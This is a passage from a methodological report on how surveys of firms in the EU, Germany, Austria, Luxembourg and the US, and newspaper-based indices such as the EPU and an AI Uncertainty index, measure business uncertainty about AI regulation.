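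| Austrian information and consulting firms | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use or plan to use AI, % of all firms | 46 | 75 |
| Cite legal doubt, % of firms using or planning AI | 31 | 39 |
| Cite legal doubt, % of the other firms | 20 | 17 |
| Cite legal doubt, % of all firms (calculated) | 25 | 34 |

Legal uncertainty fell among firms without AI but rose by about a third among firms overall, so a researcher who surveyed only firms without AI would have concluded that the law was becoming clearer.

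The cause of the rise is less certain. The 2026 wave took place while the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal, so a good measure of regulatory uncertainty should have increased. But worries about data protection grew faster, from 34% to 46% of firms with AI, and Gavac and Fürst suggest that more powerful AI tools may explain both increases. Two waves, two years apart, are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

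The Austrian 39% and Bitkom's 53% are also hard to compare directly because firms named different numbers of obstacles. Bitkom asked for the biggest obstacles, yet the average firm named nearly five of the thirteen listed, while Austrian firms with AI named about two of nine. One way to adjust is to divide the share of firms naming the legal item by the average share for all items on the same list. This gives 1.4 for Bitkom's survey and 1.6 for the Austrian one, so legal doubt may be a slightly bigger obstacle in Austria, relative to other problems.

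### Firms that see no use for AI

The Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, interviews the same establishments every year and first asked them about their use of AI in 2025. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026), in *Nutzung und Verwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in Betrieben in Baden-Württemberg*, analyse the answers from Baden-Württemberg, where 59% of establishments neither used nor planned to use AI. Of these, 87% said they had no use for it. Far fewer cited a lack of knowledge, incompatibility with existing structures, legal uncertainty or data protection.

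Among craft businesses, such as joiners and bakers, that neither used AI nor planned to, about 87% saw no application for it and about 30% cited legal uncertainty. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% gave both reasons. Clearer rules would therefore do little for more than half of the businesses citing legal uncertainty, because those businesses also saw no use for AI.

This supports the EU survey's filter, which skips the question for such firms. It also suggests that a simple check for any tick-list would be to publish how many firms both cite legal doubt and say that AI is useful to them. Because the panel follows the same establishments, repeating the questions could show whether firms that cited legal uncertainty in 2025 went on to adopt AI, which the EU's published totals cannot show.

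### Surveys without a question on unclear AI rules

Some of the largest business surveys include no question suited to measuring perceived regulatory uncertainty about AI. One example is the annual survey of small and medium-sized firms in Germany by the state-owned development bank KfW. Zimmermann (2026), in *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz vor allem in Unternehmen*, uses about 6,800 responses from spring 2025 and reprints the AI questions, which cover only whether a firm used AI and which kinds.

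*Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), a survey of 4,686 firms by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), asked about legal uncertainty in digitalisation and data use, but not in AI. In the survey, 32% of firms named legal uncertainty as a challenge of digitalisation, and about 60% named it as a challenge of using data. The same firms answered both questions in the same weeks, so changing the topic was enough to nearly double the share, and neither figure can be used as an estimate for AI.

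Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), a poll of 604 firms from early 2026, has a similar limit. The most common obstacle to digitalisation was data protection requirements, at 77%, which is closer to regulatory burden than to uncertainty. No obstacle on the published list concerns AI rules.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks firms that do not plan to use AI in the next six months, or do not know whether they will, to select their reasons. The only legal option is "Laws and regulations prevent or restrict use of AI", so a company whose lawyers cannot decide whether a state law applies to its product must choose "Other" or a related reason, such as privacy.

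According to the U.S. Census Bureau's April *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel reports once every twelve weeks. The Bureau asked the AI questions from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, exactly one full round. President Trump signed the order against state AI laws on 11 December, so about a third of the sample was due to report before or around the signing and the rest afterwards. If the survey had included an option for unclear rules, it would have been close to a natural experiment on a change in American AI policy.

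The *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, conducted by Ipsos for the European Commission, covered 9,640 enterprises in the EU, Norway, Iceland and the UK. The phone survey took place in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. When asked how serious each obstacle was, 33% of firms rated liability for potential damage a major barrier, and 29% said the same of the need for new laws or regulation. Firms' legal concerns about AI therefore predate the Act, and at least some of the concerns they report today would probably remain if it were repealed.

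### The surveys side by side

German and Austrian wordings appear in translation. The EU's question is there for comparison.

| Survey and date | Firms | Question or answer option | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU statistical offices, 2025 | 157,000, 10 or more people | Lack of clarity about the legal consequences | Considered AI, do not use it | 53.6% |
| Bundesnetzagentur, Oct–Dec 2024 | 808, all sizes | Legal uncertainty limits use of AI | Use, plan or consider AI | 54% |
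| Bitkom, July–Aug 2025 | 604, 20 or more staff | Unsettled by legal hurdles or unclear points | All firms | 53% |
| Same survey | | Worry about future legal limits on the technology | All firms | 35% |
| Same survey | | Is your company affected by the AI Act? | All firms | 30% still checking, 11% have not looked into it |
| Same survey | | How much effort will implementing the AI Act take? | 138 firms that say they are affected | 93% rather high or very high |
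| Gavac and Fürst for the Austrian chamber, early 2026 | 4,261 establishments | Lack of clarity about legal consequences | Use or plan AI | 39% |
| Same survey | | Same option | Neither use nor plan AI | 17% |
| Gasparro and Wiemann, panel wave of 2025 | 573 establishments | Legal uncertainties | Neither use nor plan AI | About 30% of craft firms |
| DIHK, Nov 2025 | 4,686 | Legal uncertainties, in digitalisation and in data use | All participants | 32% and about 60% |
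| U.S. Census Bureau, Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | Sample of 1.2 million | Laws and regulations prevent or restrict use of AI | No plan to use AI, or do not know | No option for unclear rules |
| Zimmermann for KfW, spring 2025 | About 6,800 | None | – | No item on AI rules |
| Ipsos for the Commission, 2020 | 9,640 | Need for new laws, and liability for damage, as a major barrier | All firms | 29% and 33% |

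Trade associations and chambers paid for four of these surveys and have an interest in the answers. A later section discusses the effects of sponsorship and of firms choosing whether to take part.

### What each kind of question can reach

Most of the questions in the table ask respondents to tick reasons or obstacles on a list. These questions are quick to answer and easy to repeat, but like the EU's item they do not separate the parts of regulatory uncertainty. Bitkom's wording also includes legal hurdles, so a firm can tick the box even if it knows exactly which hurdle it faces. Bitkom's separate item on future legal limits is better defined because it covers only rules that do not exist yet, though "worry" refers more to how bad a firm expects those rules to be than to how widely the possible rules differ.

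Ipsos's ratings show how serious firms consider each obstacle, which tick-box answers don't. But the ratings help only if the item is clear. A firm that rates the need for new laws as a major barrier may be waiting for laws that would settle its legal position, or it may fear them.

Bitkom's question about whether the AI Act affects the company is probably the most informative one in the table, because it names a law, is put to every firm, and lets firms answer that they are still checking. A year after the Act entered into force, 41% of firms either were still checking or had not looked into it. In Milliken's terms, the firms still checking have effect uncertainty, because they know that the law exists but not what it means for them. The question separates them from the firms that have not looked into it, which are uninformed. If clear guidelines on high-risk systems appear, the share still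 checking should fall, while the share ticking legal doubt on a list might not change at all.

Some firms answered the same question confidently but wrongly. Bitkom points out that the Act obliges every company that uses AI to train its staff. Although 36% of the firms used AI, only 24% said that the Act affected them, so at least a third of AI users did not recognise a duty they already had. Some of these were still checking, and others thought the Act did not apply to them. The second group has no perceived uncertainty, although its legal position is poor.

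Many firms also seem to have wrongly put themselves in the Act's high-risk class. Of the 138 firms that considered themselves affected, about 70% expected to have at least one high-risk system, and only 2% expected none. The 70% would be about 16% of all firms. Yet the AI users in the sample mostly applied AI to customer contact (88%) and marketing (57%), which the high-risk list largely does not cover. Only 14% of them, or about 5% of all firms, used it in human resources, where the Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. Other uses can also count as high-risk, so the comparison is rough.

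Survey questions about the expected effect of a named law mostly measure burden or attitudes to the law. The 93% of affected firms that expect a high effort are making a confident forecast. When 56% of all firms agreed that the Act brings German companies more disadvantages than advantages, they were giving an opinion about the law.

Response uncertainty, which is not knowing what to do about the rules, gets the least attention. In 2026 the Austrian survey added an option for not knowing whom to ask for advice or support, and 12% of firms with AI chose it. The Bundesnetzagentur asked what would help firms use AI more. Help with meeting legal requirements appealed to 64%, and hearing about other companies' experience appealed to 78%. Every option appealed to a majority, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. Legal help came last, even though more than half of the firms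 using or considering AI reported legal uncertainty. Many of them may want an example to copy more than an explanation of the law.

### AI developers and open-source maintainers

These surveys describe companies that buy AI far better than those that build it. Only 1% of firms in Bitkom's sample, about six companies, said that the AI Act affected them as a provider, which is roughly anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. But 12% of AI users, or about 4% of all firms, told Bitkom that they build AI into their own products and services, and some of them may be providers without knowing it.

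The Austrian survey comes closer to covering AI developers, since 16% of the firms with AI offer it to customers as a service. The share is 20% in consulting, accounting and IT, the highest of any branch except a very small group of telecoms companies. Legal doubt in that branch was 37%, slightly below the average for the whole section, while among printing firms, of which 11% sell AI services, it was 48%. These figures don't suggest that selling AI goes with more legal doubt, but they are averages for whole branches, and a consultancy that sells chatbots is very different from a laboratory that trains large models.

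The gap results from the survey methods. Survey firms draw their samples from business registers and company databases, which may omit a start-up or list it under software or consulting. Volunteers who maintain open-source models are usually not companies, so they are not sampled, although they too face questions about the AI Act's partial exemption for open-source software. There are too few developers of the most capable models for a percentage to mean much, and each has a lobbying position to protect.

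The German initiative appliedAI surveyed European AI start-ups about the EU AI Act in 2022. The Act was then a draft, and lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, so the answers are only of historical interest. A useful follow-up survey would ask developers which duties they believe apply to them under the final text and under US state laws such as California's SB 53. For the largest developers, annual reports and statements to investors may be a better source than any questionnaire.

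### Asking for probabilities

The results in the table do not cover timing or enforcement, two of the four parts of regulatory uncertainty. None shows when a firm expects a rule to apply, how likely it thinks a postponement is, or whether it expects an authority to check. They also do not measure how uncertain each firm is. A firm that thinks a duty has a 10% chance of applying to it and one that thinks the chance is 50% may both tick "legal uncertainty", or both leave it blank.

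Central banks have a tested method for measuring uncertainty. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives give five possible growth rates for their own sales over the next year, from lowest to highest, and a probability for each. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel uses the same kind of question with finance directors. An average and a spread can be calculated from each answer, as with the Philadelphia Fed's forecasters. The spreads are informative, since executives in the Atlanta panel who gave wider ranges later made larger forecasting errors.

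The same format would distinguish how much firms expect AI rules to cost from how uncertain they are about that cost. Suppose two firms each estimate the cost as a share of revenue in five scenarios, and both assign those scenarios probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%.

| | Five possible costs, % of revenue | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
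| Firm B | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Firm B has the larger burden and Firm A the greater uncertainty. Asked about "legal hurdles or unclear points", both would probably say yes.

One probability is enough to measure a firm's uncertainty about whether a rule will apply by a certain date. If the firm puts the chance at *p*, its uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. With many firms, an analyst should calculate each firm's uncertainty first and then average the results, because averaging the probabilities first can confuse disagreement with uncertainty. The average probability is 50% when every firm says 50% and is as unsure as it can be, but it is also 50% when half say 0% and half say 100%, in which case the firms disagree and none of them is unsure.

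A question like this could have tracked uncertainty about the Digital Omnibus. In April 2026, a survey might have asked for the probability that the high-risk duties would apply on 2 August. Answers near 50% would have shown uncertainty about timing, and they should have dropped to almost zero after the Omnibus was published in July. The forecasts could then have been scored against what happened. Forecasts about how the law will be interpreted are harder to score, since it may take years before a court decides whether a given product counts as high-risk.

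Executives can answer such questions about politics as well as sales. Before Britain left the EU, the Bank of England's panel survey asked firms how likely they thought a no-deal exit was, and later when they expected the uncertainty over Brexit to end. The missing questions on AI would be very similar.

The method needs respondents who are comfortable with percentages, and it takes longer than ticking a box. The Census Bureau collected five-point forecasts from manufacturers in one survey, then tried to extend the method to two surveys that run more often before moving the effort elsewhere. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey records only whether firms expect things to rise, fall or stay the same, which rules the method out. *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary of the official notice by the training company Learn Laws, reports that in September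 2026 the bureau proposed a new core question on business uncertainty and a repeat of the AI questions with minor changes. The uncertainty question is about business in general, so it will not show whether AI rules are the cause. Adding an option for unclear rules to the AI list would take respondents a few seconds.

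## What distorts survey answers about regulation

Even a well-worded question can produce misleading results if it reaches the wrong firms, or if the person who replies doesn't know the answer or is unwilling to give it. The questionnaire can also influence the answers, and people who quote the results can distort them.

### Which firms take part

Firms that care about a subject are the most likely to answer a voluntary survey on it. *AI and GenAI in Luxembourg Industry* (2026), a survey by Luxembourg's industrial federation, FEDIL, and the national innovation agency, Luxinnovation, received 136 replies between January and March 2026. Of these respondents, 59% had generative AI in production or in use across the company, while only 20% of EU firms used AI of any kind in 2025. Luxembourg may well be ahead of the EU average, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to reply. For questions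 about the law, this selection probably pushes the result up, because firms with AI projects or complaints about the rules have the most to report.

The volunteers also change from year to year. The table combines FEDIL's account of its respondents with the challenges listed in Luxinnovation's *2026 AI and GenIA Survey* (2026).

| Share of respondents, % | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 staff | 32 | 53 |
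| Manufacturing | 28 | 18 |
| Information and communication technology | 16 | 21 |
| Cite lack of expertise | 71 | 43 |
| Cite cost | 21 | 42 |

FEDIL promises a "robust" year-on-year analysis in its foreword, but advises readers in a note beside the respondents' profile to compare the years carefully. The 2026 sample has far more small firms, which may always have worried more about cost. That could explain the rise in concern about cost, which FEDIL attributes to a "maturity effect" in which firms moving from pilots to full use find out what AI really costs.

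The larger share of small firms in the sample cannot explain the whole rise in firms citing cost, from 21% to 42%. If every firm that cited cost in 2025 was small, then 66% of small firms cited it. If no firm changed its mind, the growth of small firms from 32% to 53% of the sample would have raised the total to only about 35%. Under the more plausible assumption that small firms cited cost 20 points more often than larger ones, the change in the sample would add only about 4 points. The fall in the share of firms citing lack of expertise is also too large for firm size alone to explain.

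The mix of sectors and the list of answers also changed. Luxinnovation's *AI and GenAI in Luxembourg Industry* (2026) notes that "IT infrastructure" was not an option in 2025. In 2026, 30% chose it, and some of them might otherwise have chosen a different answer. The survey therefore cannot establish whether FEDIL is right about maturity.

Luxinnovation also reports that more companies were familiar with the EU AI Act than in 2025. This is easier to believe, because the sample had shifted towards smaller companies, which tend to know less about the Act. But the sample also had a larger share of technology firms, which would tend to raise familiarity.

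A compulsory survey like Ireland's avoids self-selection, but it requires a law and a form short enough for firms to tolerate. Random selection helps much less when firms can decline. The Bundesnetzagentur's interviewers completed interviews at only about one in ten of the listed addresses, and the firms that took part may differ from those that did not.

Surveying the same firms each year, as Germany's Institute for Employment Research does, separates changes of opinion from changes in the sample. It would also solve the problem of the changing group behind the EU figure. But firms drop out or close, and a panel misses new AI start-ups unless researchers keep adding them. Answering questions about AI law every year may also prompt firms to look up the law, making them less typical over time.

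Reweighting Luxembourg's 2026 answers to match the 2025 mix of firms would be cheaper. But only about 14 respondents have 250 to 1,000 staff, so a single firm would change the result for that group by about seven percentage points.

### One person answers for the whole firm

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 2,773 leaders, from directors up to chief executives, in 14 countries between July and September 2024. In the fourth report of *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte (2025) found that the most senior respondents worried less about regulatory compliance than the others and expected their organisations to overcome obstacles sooner. Deloitte suggests that top executives may still be acting as cheerleaders for the technology.

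If this pattern holds elsewhere, the Luxembourg survey understates concern about the law, because 61% of its respondents were top managers. McNeeley's study of drug manufacturers found a different divide, with legal and regulatory staff less uncertain than general managers. The most uncertain person in a firm may therefore be a middle manager who has to apply the rules without having studied them. The choice of respondent can thus bias the result in either direction. Respondents may also be confident but wrong, like the AI users in Bitkom's survey who did not recognise a duty they already had.

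A thorough remedy is to survey several people in each firm. McNeeley did this, but fewer than a third of the companies approached took part, and those that did averaged fewer than three replies each. Each extra respondent makes the survey more expensive and a refusal more likely. Recording each respondent's job and publishing the results by role costs almost nothing and would at least show whether a change between two years comes from a change in who filled in the form.

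### What sponsors and respondents stand to gain

Firms that want lighter regulation have a motive to call the rules unclear, and respondents often know that their answers will reach lawmakers. FEDIL, for example, collects companies' concerns through its AI forum and passes them to national and European policymakers. Companies have a similar motive when they speak to investors.

Survey sponsors have interests too, and they choose the questions and the headline. London Loves Tech's *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty* reports a survey by the law firm Dentons of 450 business leaders in Britain, Ireland and the Middle East. It says 69% of respondents had delays, which it blames on an "ambiguity trap" in the law. Dentons sells advice on this problem. In the same survey, 98% thought that AI would bring in more revenue than human employees by 2042. Such wide agreement about something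 so speculative suggests that the respondents were unusual or that the question was very easy to agree with, and either would make the 69% figure less reliable as well.

A sponsor that would benefit from lighter rules doesn't always get survey results that show regulation as the main obstacle. Google would benefit from such rules, but in a poll carried out for it, European business leaders cited cybersecurity (26%) and inaccurate output (24%) more often than legal requirements and liabilities (22%) or current or future regulation (17%) as reasons for not using more AI. *Making AI work for Europe* (Decastro and Bransden, 2026), a report by the polling company Ipsos that Google also commissioned, cites the poll.

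The poll also splits legal worries into two items. Between 22% and 39% of leaders had some legal worry, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A sponsor can therefore make regulation look like a smaller or larger concern by splitting or merging the options.

Not all companies want less regulation. In the first Deloitte survey, in late 2023, 78% of leaders agreed that the spread of generative AI would require more regulation by governments. The true share may be lower, because people tend to agree with survey statements, but given this result it still seems unlikely that most respondents exaggerate their confusion to get rules removed.

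There is little direct evidence of how much firms exaggerate regulatory uncertainty in surveys to influence policy. It is easy to show that they have a motive, but an insincere answer looks the same as a sincere one. In Eurostat's EU survey, which no lobby runs, more than half of the firms that had considered AI also reported this uncertainty, so lobby sponsorship did not create the complaint.

Researchers could test sincerity by asking respondents who report unclear rules which rule they mean and what is unclear about it. A firm that is only complaining would struggle to answer, but so would a small firm that is truly confused and has no lawyer. The question would therefore undercount some of the most uncertain firms. Another remedy is a publicly funded survey run by a body with no stake in the answer.

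### The barrier paradox

In innovation surveys, the firms most engaged with a technology often report the most obstacles, because they have run into them. *What hampers innovation?* (D'Este, Iammarino, Savona and von Tunzelmann, 2012) used a British innovation survey to distinguish deterring barriers, which stop a firm from starting, from revealed barriers, which a firm discovers along the way. A firm may well continue despite a revealed barrier.

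Revealed and deterring barriers both appear in the 15 expert interviews that Ipsos held for its report. A Danish business representative told Decastro and Bransden that front runners in AI were "surprised how much legal stuff there is". An Italian academic described firms that could use their data lawfully but hold back rather than take the risk. The Danish firms have met a revealed barrier and the Italian firms something closer to a deterring one, but both would give the same answer on a questionnaire.

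In the Austrian survey, firms using or planning to use AI cited legal doubt more than twice as often as other firms in 2026, which fits the paradox. Reported doubt can therefore rise simply because more firms take up AI. If the share citing legal doubt had stayed at its 2024 level in each group while more firms took up AI, the overall share would still have risen by about 3 percentage points. It actually rose by about 8 points, so the spread of AI accounts for more than a third of the increase.

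The rest came from growing doubt among firms with AI. These firms may have found the law less clear, or they may have moved on to projects that raise harder legal questions, which would be the barrier paradox again within this group.

The pattern could also arise because large firms and firms in regulated industries adopt AI more often and employ more lawyers, who notice problems. In that case, a firm's size or industry would explain both its AI use and the obstacles it reports, and using AI wouldn't itself reveal the obstacles. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by surveying the same firms before and after they adopt AI.

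A high uncertainty score doesn't show that the law is holding firms back, since it may come from firms that are adopting AI and reading the law closely. A low score isn't reassuring either, because it may come from firms that have never thought about the law. Scores are only comparable between firms at a similar stage of adoption, which is a reason to publish them separately for firms that use AI, firms that plan to, and the rest.

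It also helps to ask firms what they did in response to regulation. An anchored scale, in which each answer describes a concrete event, could let a firm say that it noticed unclear rules but changed nothing, took legal advice and went ahead, delayed a project, or dropped one. The last two answers would identify firms that the law slowed down. This question takes longer to answer than a tick-box and relies on someone remembering why a project was dropped. It also prevents comparison with earlier years unless the survey keeps the old question beside it for a while.

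### What the questionnaire puts into people's heads

The cleanest way to test whether a survey changes the answers it collects is to give different versions to randomly chosen groups. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is then due to the version they received.

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen, Webb and Cuéllar (2019) showed randomly chosen groups of American managers information about different kinds of AI regulation, then asked how they would use AI and divide a budget. Managers who had read about regulation intended to use AI less. They gave more weight to issues such as safety and transparency, and planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy and less on training staff and buying AI products.

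The study predates generative AI, so the managers had older and narrower tools in mind, and it measured intentions rather than conduct. The effects may be quite different in size now. Still, a few lines about regulation were enough to change what managers said about AI, so a questionnaire that describes the AI Act before asking about obstacles will probably elicit more legal worries than one that asks first.

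Information given in a survey can also affect firms long after the survey ends. Decastro and Bransden describe a 2025 experiment by Menkhoff that gave some managers of German firms information on the productivity gains from AI. Those managers revised their beliefs about what AI could do for their own firms, and the firms were significantly more likely to introduce AI within a year. The information was about benefits, not rules, but the result suggests that a panel survey that informs its respondents may change the firms it is meant to observe.

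The order of questions matters as well. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the general public by researchers in Stockholm and Gothenburg, presents its blocks of questions on the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. Each person's answers may still depend on what came first, but the effects largely cancel out over the whole sample. Business surveys could also randomise their lists of obstacles. People reading a list tend to favour the options near the top, and the Commission's list for the EU survey puts unclear legal consequences sixth of eight, which may lower the share of firms that choose it. Randomising the order is easy in an online form but awkward on paper or by phone.

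The number of options a respondent may choose can also distort survey answers. Deloitte asked what had most held organisations back in developing and deploying generative AI, and allowed up to three answers. In the 14 countries covered by both surveys, the share choosing "worries about complying with regulations" rose from 28% in late 2023 to 38% in the summer of 2024. If the samples were random, the rise is far too large to be due to chance, and the EU adopted the AI Act between the two surveys.

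But when respondents can tick only three obstacles, whether they tick one depends partly on how much the others worry them. Suppose an organisation's worries, in order, are talent, data, cost and compliance. It ticks the first three. If it then hires the engineers it needs, compliance moves up to third place and gets a tick, although the organisation is no more worried about it than before. Deloitte reports that access to technical talent had become less pressing over the year, and one obstacle on the list fell by ten points. Some of the rise in compliance worries could come from this kind of reshuffling. Asking respondents to rate every obstacle separately would prevent it, but would make the form longer.

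Organisations' reports of what they did changed less. In the first survey, 47% said they were monitoring regulatory requirements and ensuring compliance. By May and June 2024, the figure was 49% (Deloitte, 2024), a change small enough to be chance, while worries about compliance had already reached 36%. Either organisations became more worried without doing more about it, or the question about worry is more sensitive to its context in the survey than the question about conduct.

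An open question, unlike a list, does not suggest answers. If a manager mentions unclear law when asked "What, if anything, has held back your use of AI?", the concern is probably real. But someone has to read and classify thousands of answers, and many respondents will write nothing or only the first thing that comes to mind. An open question would therefore find a smaller share of respondents citing unclear law than a list would. A fair comparison would give each form to a random half of the same sample.

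### How 47% became a barrier

A survey result can also change after publication. Shen (2025), *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, studies how AI affects stock prices. As evidence that regulation worries firms, the introduction states that 47% of executives cite regulatory uncertainty as a top barrier to adopting AI. It cites Deloitte's 2024 *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise: Now decides next*, which is the title of a series of quarterly reports in which 47% appears several times.

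| What respondents told Deloitte | Survey dates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worries about complying with regulations have held us back | Oct–Dec 2023 | 28% |
| Same | May–June 2024 | 36% |
| Same | July–Sept 2024 | 38% |
| Ability to comply with regulations is among our biggest governance concerns | Oct–Dec 2023 | 33% |
| We monitor regulatory requirements and ensure compliance | Oct–Dec 2023 | 47% |
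| We educate our employees sufficiently about generative AI | Oct–Dec 2023 | 47% |
| Overcoming the barriers to scaling will take 12 months or more (top executives only) | July–Sept 2024 | 47% |

The most likely origin is the fifth row. Deloitte's January 2024 report lists monitoring regulatory requirements among the ways organisations manage the risks of generative AI. A firm that monitors the rules is probably better informed about them than one that doesn't. Shen's introduction, or an intermediate source, probably misreported this precaution as an obstacle.

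Calling it "regulatory uncertainty" was a further change, and Deloitte had already made a similar one. Its survey question on barriers includes an option about worries over complying with regulation, which could equally refer to the burden of compliance. Yet in its summary of the year's results, Deloitte writes that "regulatory uncertainty" had risen among organisations' concerns. Anyone who read only the summary would think the survey had measured uncertainty.

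The label "executives" also left out details about who was surveyed. According to Deloitte (2024), every respondent to the first survey was a director or above at an organisation already piloting or implementing generative AI. They came from six broad industries, including government. On its own, "executives" suggests business leaders in general, including those whose companies had never used AI.

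The error does not affect Shen's results, which rest on company conference calls and stock returns, but readers who take the 47% from the introduction will repeat it and cite a finance paper as the source. An accurate statement based on the first survey would be that 28% of senior staff at organisations already working with generative AI named worries about complying with regulations as one of up to three things holding them back. The qualifications may have been lost because they are hard to fit into an introduction.

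## How newspaper indices of uncertainty are built

Newspaper indices avoid some of the problems of surveys because they don't rely on people's responses. A researcher searches digital archives, counts the articles that use certain words, and turns the counts into one number a month. The series can go back decades, and a new value can appear almost as soon as the month ends. But the index is based on what journalists write, and firms may be more or less uncertain than the coverage suggests.

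Most of these indices follow the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index, which Baker, Bloom and Davis introduced in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), with US data starting in 1985. They wanted to capture uncertainty about who will make economic policy, what they will decide and when, and what the economic effects will be, including the effects of inaction.

### From articles to an index number

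Baker and colleagues searched the archives of ten large American newspapers, among them the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three lists:

- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

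Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" count too. The table shows what happens to the counts for one month, using two invented papers.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with a term from all three lists | 40 | 15 |
| All articles that month | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Share | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Standard deviation of the share, in percentage points | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Score (share ÷ standard deviation) | 4 | 2 |

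Taking a share of all articles keeps a paper from scoring higher just because it prints more. Dividing that share by its standard deviation stops a paper whose coverage swings widely from dominating the index. The standard deviation measures how much the share usually moves from month to month, and Baker and colleagues calculate it over a fixed period, 1985 to 2009.

The average of the two scores is 3. The last step divides it by the average over a base period, again 1985 to 2009 in the real index, and multiplies by 100. If the base-period average was 1.5, the index is 100 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 200.

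A value of 200 means that, after scaling, matching articles were twice as common as in an average month of the base period, not that people were twice as unsure. The American index was 387 in January 2026, up from 290 in December, according to the *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* page on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The choice of denominator affects the index. If Paper A drops its sports pages and prints 4,000 articles instead of 5,000, its share rises to 1.0% and its score to 5. The index then rises from 200 to 233 with no additional articles about policy. Buliskeria, Baxa and Šestořád (2024), in *Uncertain Trends in Economic Policy Uncertainty*, recalculated the indices for European countries and found that the long-run trends for Germany, France and Britain depend on a rather arbitrary choice of how to normalise the counts. Baker and colleagues could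 not obtain the total number of articles for some papers outside the United States, so they divided by the number containing the word "today".

The index can also move when the set of newspapers changes. If a third newspaper with a score of 6 joins the example, the average rises to 4 and the index to 267, although the first two newspapers' scores have not changed. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), which covers six newspapers from January 2000 to June 2026, includes an adjustment for newspapers that join later. Baker and colleagues publish a daily American index from Newsbank, an archive of about 1,500 newspapers, but prefer the ten-newspaper version for comparisons over long periods because newspapers enter and leave the archive.

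### Choosing the words

Baker and colleagues chose their policy terms by experiment. Students read thousands of articles that already mentioned the economy and uncertainty. When an article did discuss uncertainty about policy, the student noted the policy words in that passage. Fifteen words came up often, including "tax", "budget" and "war" as well as the final six. A computer then tried about 32,000 combinations of four or more of these words, and the researchers kept the one that agreed best with the students' judgments. (The next section looks at how well it agreed.)

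Vocabulary also changes over time. For an index that goes back to 1900, Baker and colleagues added "tariff" and "war" to the policy list and "business", "industry", "commerce" and "commercial" to the economy list. An index of AI rules would face the same problem within a few years, because almost nobody wrote "generative AI" before 2022.

The short list of uncertainty words filters out many articles. Newsbank holds more than 8,000 articles about the partial shutdown of the American government in the winter of 1995–96. Less than a quarter of them mention the economy, less than 2% mention uncertainty, and only 1% mention both. The EPU index therefore shows no large spike, which suggests that for this event at least, the method distinguished uncertainty from the attention given to a big political story.

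### The AI Uncertainty index

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Juan Reyes applies the same method to AI. Reyes starts with 34,187 articles from Factiva, a Dow Jones news database that labels articles with subject codes. The articles are coded for artificial intelligence or related subjects, such as machine learning and automation. They come from 20 outlets: ten American newspapers, seven British outlets including the *Financial Times* and Reuters, and Agence France Presse, DW News and Euronews for the euro area.

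Reyes tries to keep only original reporting by removing 30 kinds of content, including sport, press releases, editorials, opinion columns, analyses and interviews. This is questionable for a measure of perceived uncertainty, because doubt about rules would often appear in interviews with worried executives or columns on unclear laws. Reyes also counts only English-language articles, so the index misses the French and German press, which follows the EU AI Act closely. Baker and colleagues searched their foreign newspapers in the local language.

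An article then has to contain a term from each of three lists. The paper prints a shorter version of the lists in the main text and a longer one in an appendix. A hyphen in the lists stands for any word ending.

| List | Main text | Examples of extra terms in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence", "deep learning", "generative ai", "large language model", "machine learning", "neural network", "anthropic", "amazon", "amd", "apple", "chatgpt", "claude", "deepseek", "gemini", "google", "grok", "llama", "meta", "microsoft", "nvidia", "openai", "perplexity", "sora" | "alphabet", "chatbot", "copilot", "oracle", "softbank" |
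| Economy | "econom-", "employ-", "growth", "job-", "layoff", "macroeconom-", "microeconom-", "output", "productivit-", "recession", "unemploy-", "wage-" | "business-", "labo-", "market-", "trad-", "work-" |
| Uncertainty | "uncert-", "ambigu-", "fluctu-", "risk-", "unknown-", "unpredict-", "volat-" | "anxi-", "concern-", "doubt-", "fear-", "unclear", "worry" |

A note in the main text calls the appendix terms "alternative keywords", but the appendix presents them as the filter itself, so it is unclear which list produced the published series. The choice of list could make a large difference, because nearly every article about AI contains a word beginning with "work" or "market", and many contain "concern".

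The arithmetic is the same as for the EPU index, with a base period of January 2016 to December 2022. Reyes chose those years because they were relatively stable and came before the surge of interest in generative AI. Each outlet's standard deviation comes from the same years, which gives great weight to outlets that wrote little about AI before 2023. For example, if two outlets' shares of matching articles had standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points in the base period, and both shares then rise by 0.3 points, the first outlet's score rises by 30 and the second's by 3. Reyes plots the series for each outlet, so readers can check whether a few of them dominate.

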